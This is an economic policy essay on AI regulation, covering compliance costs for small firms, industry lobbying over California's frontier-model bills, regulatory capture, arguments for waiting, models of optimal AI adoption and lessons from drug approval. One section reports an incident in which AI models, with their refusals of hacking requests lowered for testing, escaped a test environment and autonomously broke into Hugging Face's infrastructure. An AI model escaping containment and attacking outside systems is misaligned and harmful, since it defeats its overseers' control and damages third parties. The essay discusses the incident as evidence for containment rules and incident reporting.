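The main reason to expect strict rules to hurt small firms is that part of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose testing, documentation and legal advice cost any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in sales, but 50 per cent for one with $20 million. The smaller firm would probably close or sell itself to a larger one.

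Exempting small firms removes most of this problem. Illinois' SB 315, for example, exempts firms with revenue below $500 million. With that threshold, a covered firm in the example would pay at most 2 per cent of its revenue ($10 million out of $500 million), and the small firm would pay nothing.

An exemption based only on revenue would let a well-funded new company avoid the rules if it trained a very capable model before earning any revenue. The exemption also gives a firm just under the threshold a weak incentive to stay there. If the firm earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, another $50 million in sales would cover the whole cost of complying.

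Mandatory waiting periods may harm small firms more than paperwork does. A large developer that must hold back a new model for 90 days can keep selling its older ones. A start-up that spends $40 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $120 million while it waited.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gives some evidence of how costly rules affect competition among technology companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook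 gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their evidence comes largely from comparing the periods before and after the law, so other causes are hard to rule out completely.

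Both studies support the fear that strict rules hurt small firms when the rules apply to firms of every size. GDPR covers a two-person app developer as well as Google. An AI law that exempted firms below $500 million would not cover most firms of the kind GDPR hurt, so these results are a better argument for an exemption than against AI safety rules in general.

### What the companies lobbied for

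*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, conducted in January and February 2024. Most worked in government, universities or think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

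One of those three, an economist at an American think tank, said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The $10 million in the example above would add 1 per cent to that. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law. Complying costs that company little, while its competitors have to catch up.

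Most interviewees did not think capture of American AI policy had already happened. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. The interviews also took place before California's main legislative fights over frontier models, which showed what the companies would do when a bill was close to passing.

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to audits. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI, which had asked the U.S. Senate for licensing a year earlier, argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, won some, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the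 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly on the grounds that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies on disclosure and incident reporting. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements, and several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

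Campaign money came mainly from opponents of strict state rules. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's bill on frontier models. Meta set up committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

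Over these two years, most of the largest companies worked to stop or weaken rules that would have applied mainly to themselves. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls this kind of industry pressure "corrosive capture". Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, may have opposed the rules partly out of fear for small firms, but that doesn't explain why Google and Meta also opposed them. Google and Meta would have had little reason to fight safety rules so hard if they had expected the rules to protect them from competition.

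Anthropic is the exception. It already did much of what SB 53 requires, so the law may have cost it little, as in the strategy the former staffer described. But smaller firms are exempt from the law's main duties, so the competitors it forced to catch up were OpenAI, Google and Meta. This could still have helped Anthropic commercially, though it would not have protected the largest companies from new competitors.

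One fear is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did. This counts against that route to capture, which came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. Public comments don't show what happens in private meetings, which the interviewees considered far more important.

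### The companies' calls for regulation in 2026

The companies' public position changed in September 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He had already complained in June that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, a theme of Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

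On 30 November Amodei published a second part with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release and even its training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the law would limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, every frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

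This is approval regulation, and it goes much further than SB 53. When a leading developer asks for it, the older fear about barriers to entry becomes more plausible. Amodei also opposes broad federal pre-emption, which would cancel state AI laws, and describes his principles as a minimum, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither position suggests that he is offering a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state ones.

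It is unclear whether the speed limit would help Anthropic. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a company in front may gain if everyone has to slow down. But the leader has the most capable model, so it gives up the most when it cannot use that model to build the next one. Meanwhile, its followers can learn from whatever it has released. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

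Critics have also questioned Anthropic's voluntary measures. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Tech Trenches concedes in the same post that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the news came out, but a large index provider was adding the company that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

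A more serious objection concerns enforcement. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but does not think the industry can restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. He wrote this before the second essay, which answers part of the objection with a proposal that would let the government block a model. Mowshowitz, who considers the dangers of AI very large, still finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Like most of the experts interviewed in 2024, he worries mainly that the rules will be too weak.

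Coordination between the companies is closer to an ordinary cartel. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse. Peltzman's result supports their suspicion of a private agreement, because a legislature would have to satisfy other groups too, while companies setting the pace among themselves would not. Economists who fear an AI cartel should therefore object more strongly to the exemption than to a speed limit set by law.

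### David Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said that the company was pursuing it through fear-mongering. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an article in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, reports that he repeated the accusation after Amodei's second essay, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious." He said that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress to regulate models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) or more, and that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model above that threshold, which anybody can download and adapt, would presumably face every requirement. The leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

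This is a better argument than an appeal to motive, because anyone can check it against the text of a bill. Small firms would face the full fixed cost under a computing threshold alone, but most would face none if the bill also exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue. A bank or retailer that adapted an open-weight model would still be covered, unless the bill raised the computing threshold or put the duties on the model's original developer.

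In reply to the 2025 accusation, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. His reply is a good defence of SB 53, but it doesn't answer a complaint about the threshold in a later federal bill.

OhmyNews also finds the timing of the second essay suspicious because Google had recently released Gemini 4, which by some assessments beat Anthropic's models at coding and other tasks. The outlet infers that Amodei wanted to hold back a rival that was catching up. But he had made the same argument in September, before Gemini 4 appeared, when Karpf thought that Anthropic was winning. Anthropic's position in the race is weak evidence of a selfish motive if critics infer one both when the company is ahead and when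 it is losing its lead.

Hot Air alleges that many of the people and organisations likely to serve as outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Any system that depends on private auditors risks their capture, and a law could reduce that risk by barring evaluators with such ties.

### Advantages for large firms without capture

Large firms can benefit from a rule they had no part in writing. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument that a rule matching what one group wanted is not enough to establish capture. Carpenter's 2004 article *Protection without Capture* modelled a regulator that approves products and has no bias towards any company, and found that firms already in the market could still gain an advantage.

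Peltzman similarly argued that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In his first example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, an expense that an established company can afford far more easily than a small one. In his second, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

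Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, Google's gain from GDPR was capture only if the law harmed the public overall and Google's influence helped shape it that way. The loss of competition was a harm in either case, and a legislature considering an AI safety rule should take that kind of harm into account no matter who lobbied for the rule or why.

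### What a profit motive can show

R Street argues that AI safety laws create opportunities for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That may be true, but it also recommends private governance instead of public rules, and that recommendation does depend on the magnitude of the risks. A law that gives large companies some unfair advantage may be worth having if it prevents a disaster. Dickinson does claim that the larger danger lies in how people respond to technology, but his historical cases include printing presses, magazines and elevators, none of which threatened the kind of catastrophe that advocates of AI safety rules fear.

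Suspicion of a company's motives is a reason to give its warnings less weight. Suppose somebody puts the chance of a serious AI disaster at 10 per cent, then hears a warning from a developer that would profit from regulation. If the developer would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The estimate should fall only if companies are more likely to warn of imaginary dangers than of real ones. Companies that fight regulation also profit from their position, so their reassurances should also get less weight.

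A company can profit from a rule against a real danger. Chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1986 DuPont, their largest maker, came out in favour of international limits on them. DuPont stood to gain from selling the substitutes.

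## The regulator's ignorance and the case for waiting

Even an honest regulator that no company has captured may write a bad rule because it does not know enough. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of what officials cannot know. Some free-market economists use it to argue that governments should wait until a new technology causes a harm before writing rules against that harm, because nobody can foresee what the harms will be.

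### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek set out the problem in a 1945 article, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", as an argument against central economic planning. Much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running belongs to people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty. No planner could collect it all before it went out of date, but prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though few of them know why the price rose.

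Hayek was writing about knowledge that exists but is scattered, while the argument about AI mostly concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* uses "knowledge problem" in this newer sense. It points out that the gene-editing technique CRISPR began with curiosity about repeated DNA sequences in bacteria, and that industry leaders in the 1970s could hardly believe people would want a computer at home. Policymakers who try to prevent AI's harms through regulation might therefore block its most valuable uses. Bronwyn Howell, in an American Enterprise Institute interview, similarly doubts that product-safety rules suit AI, because it is unclear what other developers will build on a model.

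Prices bring together scattered knowledge, which is a reason to prefer markets to planners. But ignorance of future harms is a problem for both. Prices cannot reflect a danger nobody has noticed, and they leave out dangers to people outside the transaction even when everybody knows about them.

Knowledge about frontier models is less scattered than knowledge about the tin market in Hayek's example. A handful of developers hold most of the test results, and a law can require them to give those results to regulators. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against letting officials decide how every industry should use AI, but much weaker against requiring disclosure and incident reporting, which give officials some of the information they lack.

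### Cochrane's case for waiting

John Cochrane, the Hoover Institution economist who objected to the July 2026 statement, has made the fullest case for waiting. He set it out in a 2024 essay, "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", much of which Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, reproduces. The argument depends on four premises:

- Nobody can foresee what a new technology will do to society.
- Rules written without experience will miss the real problems and may block great benefits.
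- Harms become visible as people use the technology.
- Once a harm is visible, there is still time to correct it.

Cochrane supports the first with history. He writes that nobody has correctly foreseen the social and political consequences of an innovation, from movable type to Twitter. *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) quotes his argument that printing led to the Reformation and a century of disastrous warfare, which nobody at the time saw coming. Historians still disagree about whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

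Cochrane supports the second premise with a list of technologies that governments stopped out of fear. China banned ocean voyages in 1430, when its ships were far larger than any in Europe. Europe has in effect banned genetically modified food, and the Bush administration restricted embryonic stem cell research in 2001. Cochrane also says that a genetically modified rice enriched with vitamin A has saved the eyesight of millions. Farmers have grown too little of it for that to be true, but its slow progress supports his point that fear of a technology can do harm.

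He says regulators also suffer from "limited information, unintended consequences, and capture". He adds that people who ask only about the dangers of AI will overrate them, and would probably rank war, a deadly pandemic or civil unrest above AI if they compared every threat to society.

For the last two premises he relies mainly on aviation. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book that now governs the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He writes that "there has always been time to learn", and notes that looms, cars and aeroplanes all had dangerous side effects, which people dealt with as they emerged.

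The essay ends with a reply to Daron Acemoglu, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. Acemoglu had written that social relations are so complex that disrupting them has unforeseen consequences, and that society urgently needs to pay more attention to the next wave of innovation. Cochrane accepts the first point but concludes that government cannot do anything in advance about unforeseeable consequences. He would rely on competition, the rule of law and existing institutions to remedy problems as they occur.

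Cochrane repeated much of this in a Cato Institute podcast interview in July 2026. He added that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how a regulation could fix it, and consider how regulation has failed before and how to avoid repeating that. He complained that the signatories of the July statement had identified no market failure, only that AI "could do something". He advised waiting to see what happens to jobs. He also said that requiring a regulator's permission for new models would invite censorship.

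The standard is a good one, but it does not require anyone to wait. In the hospital example, the developer's reason for skipping the test shows a market failure before any hospital has lost its computers, and a law requiring the test would fix it. Supporters of the law would still have to explain how it might fail, for instance if the test became a formality, but by Demsetz's rule, supporters of waiting should have to do the same for their proposal.

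### What people can foresee

Cochrane's history of failed predictions is persuasive about the subject of his essay, the effects of technology on politics and society. Nobody could have predicted the Thirty Years' War from the invention of the printing press. Physical hazards are easier to predict, and people could see without a theory of social change that boilers might explode or aeroplanes might crash. A safety test for an AI model is meant to answer this narrower kind of question.

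Sooran sums up the essay as a law: the best policy is not to regulate a technology until there is enough experience to understand its "full impact". If historians still disagree about the impact of the industrial revolution, no technology will ever meet that standard. A workable rule has to specify how much evidence is enough.

The essay also contains a counterexample to the case for waiting. Cochrane writes that an engineered virus "almost certainly" caused the recent pandemic, and that gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was what really needed regulating. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. But if he is right, a government that waited for proof of the danger would not have had it until the pandemic, even though scientists had argued publicly about the risk of such an accident for years.

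### Whether harm can be corrected after it appears

Early aviation was well suited to learning from accidents. A crash killed the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground. It left wreckage to examine, and whoever found the cause could fix it in other aircraft. Governments could ground a faulty type, and they still do. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

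Aviation's unregulated period was short. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, and today a regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. This precedent supports letting rules follow experience and eventually requiring approval. It gives no reason to think that the early stage must be free of all rules. A regulator in 1910 could not have written the safety rules for a 737, but it could have required every pilot to report accidents, and those rules would have been written sooner.

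AI resembles aviation in some respects, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo the harm it has already caused. A company can restore a website after an attack, but nobody can bring back a patient who died while the hospital's computers were down. Cochrane's last premise is therefore plausible for harms that begin small, such as errors in a customer-service chatbot, but doubtful for an attack that does most of its damage before anybody can respond.

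### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have studied this problem formally, and their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find reasons to go slowly. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. It is best for society that a sector adopt the new technology when

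αN − O > μλη [ O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g₁) ]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g₀ and g₁ are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which gives up the old technology's future output and suffers damage δ that exceeds what the new one produces. The discount rate ρ converts future losses into present ones.

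If η is zero, the right side of the equation is zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. Cochrane holds this position, and the equation shows that it depends on his premise that harm can be corrected. The more likely it is that adoption cannot be undone, the longer society should wait.

Waiting is useful in this model because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one will ever happen. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial probability of 20 per cent and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about 40 years when the technology grows at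 2.6 per cent a year.

Adoption should take almost 60 years when the growth rate is 3.8 per cent. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. A short delay also loses little when growth is rapid, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result requires the damage to be large, and when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

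The wait lasts decades because of the chosen numbers. If a disaster took two years on average to appear, two years without one would lower its probability from 20 to 8 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the values are hugely uncertain and call the work a first attempt.

They also assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto questions that assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, supposes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. If society can abandon AI after finding damage, it should adopt fully at the start whenever

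b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the value of continuing if AI proves harmless, and β is the weight on the later period.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and β is 0.9. Without a chance to learn, AI would be worth adopting only if the probability of damage were below 25 per cent. With learning, the limit rises to 39 per cent. At 35 per cent, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but to gain about 0.59 from knowing whether to continue.

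Gans also considers adoption that cannot be reversed. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent probability of damage, society would adopt AI fully if it could learn nothing more, but the chance to learn makes it better to start at about 69 per cent of full adoption. With a 28 per cent probability, society would adopt no AI without that chance, but with it, it is better to start at about 42 per cent. The table gives his general results for how the chance to learn affects the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

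| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Which of the two papers applies depends on the harm, so they do not contradict each other. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how millions of people react, which a laboratory cannot reproduce.

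Safety advocates worry most about dangers of another kind, such as a model's ability to break into a computer network, which testers can check without releasing the model to the public. Gans associates catastrophic harm mainly with a future artificial general intelligence and says that the recent push for regulation is about harms with precedents. His result in favour of speed is therefore a good argument against a general pause on ordinary uses of AI, but not against testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments that reveal harm while it can still be limited. This position is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's than the contrast between their models suggests.

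### What a regulator would need to know

Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this completely, but the government would have to know the damage in every sector. Under a cruder policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, the government lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and keeps the technology out of the most dangerous ones until it has a better safety record. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on having no regulation.

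The proof does not show that a real agency would find that policy. The agency would still have to judge which sectors are dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that regulators need some knowledge of this.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a newer model, in which people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. The company that decides how fast to expand may know more than the regulator, and it does not bear all the harm. The best policy against the worst case is a limit on how much the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

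The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose based on its own information. If the company knows nothing more, the regulator loses nothing. If the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, it does so because it sees value in caution, and in this model the slower pace is never worse for society. The regulator therefore doesn't need to discover what the company knows, which removes part of Hayek's problem, but it still needs a reasonable estimate of the technology's benefits and dangers. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models is also a speed limit, but it is fixed, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's result depends on adjusting the limit.

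All three papers assume a government that wants what is best for society and can relax a rule as soon as the evidence improves. Public choice economists would reject both assumptions. If rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, as Wolf argued and as Cochrane's example of modified food suggests, then regulating a technology can be as hard to reverse as adopting it. A government that waits to regulate keeps its options open, just as a society does when it delays a risky technology. This argument for waiting is stronger than the claim that harms can always be corrected, though it would be weaker if the law had an expiry date.

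### The agent incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026, three days after the economists released their statement, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI said the intruder was a combination of its own models, whose usual refusals of hacking requests had been reduced for testing (Hendrix 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). The models had escaped from their test environment. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known case of an AI agent system planning and carrying out such an attack on its own.

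People had foreseen this harm. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, made the same point in her title, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Nobody had predicted the date or the victim, but a regulator could have set a rule on how securely developers must contain their test systems without knowing either.

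The attack also meets Cochrane's demand for a documented market failure. OpenAI ran the test and an outside company suffered the break-in, so part of the harm from weak containment fell on someone who had no say in it.

Other features of the episode support Cochrane. The intrusion was limited and came to light, so there was time to respond, much as there was after an early plane crash. An obvious rule, requiring approval before release, would not have covered a model that escapes during testing. A legislature that had enacted only that rule in 2024 would have had the wrong target, as his argument predicts.

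The public learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence becomes public, so people who favour waiting have good reason to support mandatory incident reporting. Gans's argument for speed has a similar condition. In his model, early use is beneficial only because society cuts back when it finds harm, so people who wait for evidence get that benefit only if they act on it.

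Sceptics of regulation have not all reacted in the same way. Bourne's *That Economists' Statement About AI* notes that Cochrane's interview came out in the week after the July statement. That was about when OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, but neither Cochrane nor Bourne mentioned it. Cochrane did say that "unknown unknowns" worried him more than cyberattacks, but that early aeroplanes had been dangerous too.

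The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that often criticises the cost of regulation, moved further. A column in its *The Daily Dish* said that congressional involvement seemed overdue and that doing nothing no longer looked tenable. It pointed to a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would regulate frontier development federally and leave the states most of their power over how people use AI. The columnist changed position when the evidence came, as a rule of waiting requires, though one column is not evidence of a general change of mind.

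Lawfare warned against concluding simply that "we need regulation". Its account of June shows that the government had already intervened without a new law. Besides issuing the order to Anthropic, the government had asked OpenAI to delay a model, and OpenAI did so. Lawfare's senior editor Alan Rozenshtein described export controls as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. Postponing legislation may not reduce intervention if officials who lack a suitable law improvise with an unsuitable one.

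### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. That means strong institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information about the technology. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and published the essay in April, before the summer's incidents.

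They accept much of what Cochrane says about prediction. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Rules are also hard to change once a government has committed to them. But they think the same uncertainty counts against doing nothing. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. It may then regulate in a panic and harm the industry without protecting the public.

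Winter and Bullock also argue that supporters of a hands-off policy usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful, since nobody would let the market decide who can buy nuclear weapons. Cochrane fits this description fairly well. He expects AI to be one of the defining technologies of the age, but he compares it with the steam engine and the internet, and notes that even the biggest innovations have not raised growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. Someone who expects AI to resemble the internet can reasonably expect to have time to learn. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, start from the premise that there is a real possibility of a transition at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.

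Their plan would cost AI companies little, which meets the complaint that early rules choke innovation. It is more vulnerable to public choice objections. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on preparation, and argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify a policy's cost. They leave out of this calculation the chance that a policy does harm, although they warn elsewhere against counterproductive interventions. By Wolf's reasoning, a well-funded agency with flexible powers and nothing yet to regulate may also look for reasons to use those powers, and companies will lobby over how it uses them.

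People who want stricter rules can object that capacity alone does not prevent harm. Winter and Bullock would have government act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but they also say that building institutions cannot wait for unmistakable evidence. Writing a law takes time too, and after a veto California needed a second attempt to pass even a disclosure law for frontier developers. To reduce the delay, a legislature could decide in advance what evidence would bring a stricter rule into force, such as a second escape from a test environment or a failed security test. Officials would then have less discretion to misuse, and companies would know what to expect. The legislature would still have to choose the right trigger, which is a smaller version of the knowledge problem.

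## What drug approval and nuclear power show about safety regulators

Economists who expect a new safety regulator to fail often have two American agencies in mind. They accuse the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of letting patients die while it studies drugs that would have saved them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of making nuclear plants, a source of clean electricity, too expensive to build. Both agencies use approval regulation for safety reasons, so they are a better guide to the strictest AI proposals than Krueger's import licences.

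### Why officials fear a bad approval more than a delay

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. When an approved drug injures patients, newspapers and congressional committees can find them and trace the harm to the official who approved the drug. Rejecting or delaying an effective drug also kills people, but they die of a disease they already had, and their families rarely learn that a treatment existed. Alex Tabarrok calls these victims the "invisible graveyard".

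The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, around 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the evidence for its safety was inadequate. President Kennedy gave her a medal for this, but officials can't expect similar recognition for approving a good drug a year early.

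A decision about a new drug can show public choice reasoning in its simplest form. Suppose the drug has a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 lives over the next year and a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. Approving it now would, on average, save 450 lives and cause 100 deaths, so patients as a group would want it approved. An official who gives a death from delay only a tenth of the weight of a death from an approved drug will count the 450 lives as 45, fewer than the 100 deaths, and ask for another trial.

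The argument depends on the victims of delay going unnoticed. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments, and the agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. Officials therefore respond to deaths from delay when the people at risk know what they are missing and can organise.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

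Before 1962 an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over tests on people.

Thalidomide helped to get the law passed even though the FDA had never approved the drug. The American experience was still alarming, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, because doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, with no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born in the United States as a result.

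Critics of the law say it addressed the wrong problem. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the old law already covered safety. In a Cato Institute magazine (2024), Charles Hooper and David Henderson cite two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Henderson, who objected to the word "steer" in the July 2026 statement, and Hooper go further in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, calling the law a worse tragedy than the drug. But the new testing rules did address the careless distribution that Seidman describes, which had caused the American cases.

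Sam Peltzman, whose theory of regulation appeared three years later, was the first economist to estimate what the law cost. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how many would have appeared without the law, he used the equation

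n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures the size of the prescription market and P measures spending on doctors, both about two years earlier. N is the number of drugs companies have already introduced. Peltzman assumed that companies want a larger stock of drugs when the market grows, and that each year they close a fraction k of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. He fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about two-thirds. For the following years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

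Losing new drugs does little harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped once doctors had some experience with them. Sales hardly changed over four years. Hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs, at first bought far less of the new ones than other buyers did. But four years later the new drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled and was almost as high as their share elsewhere, so the experts had apparently come to agree with ordinary doctors.

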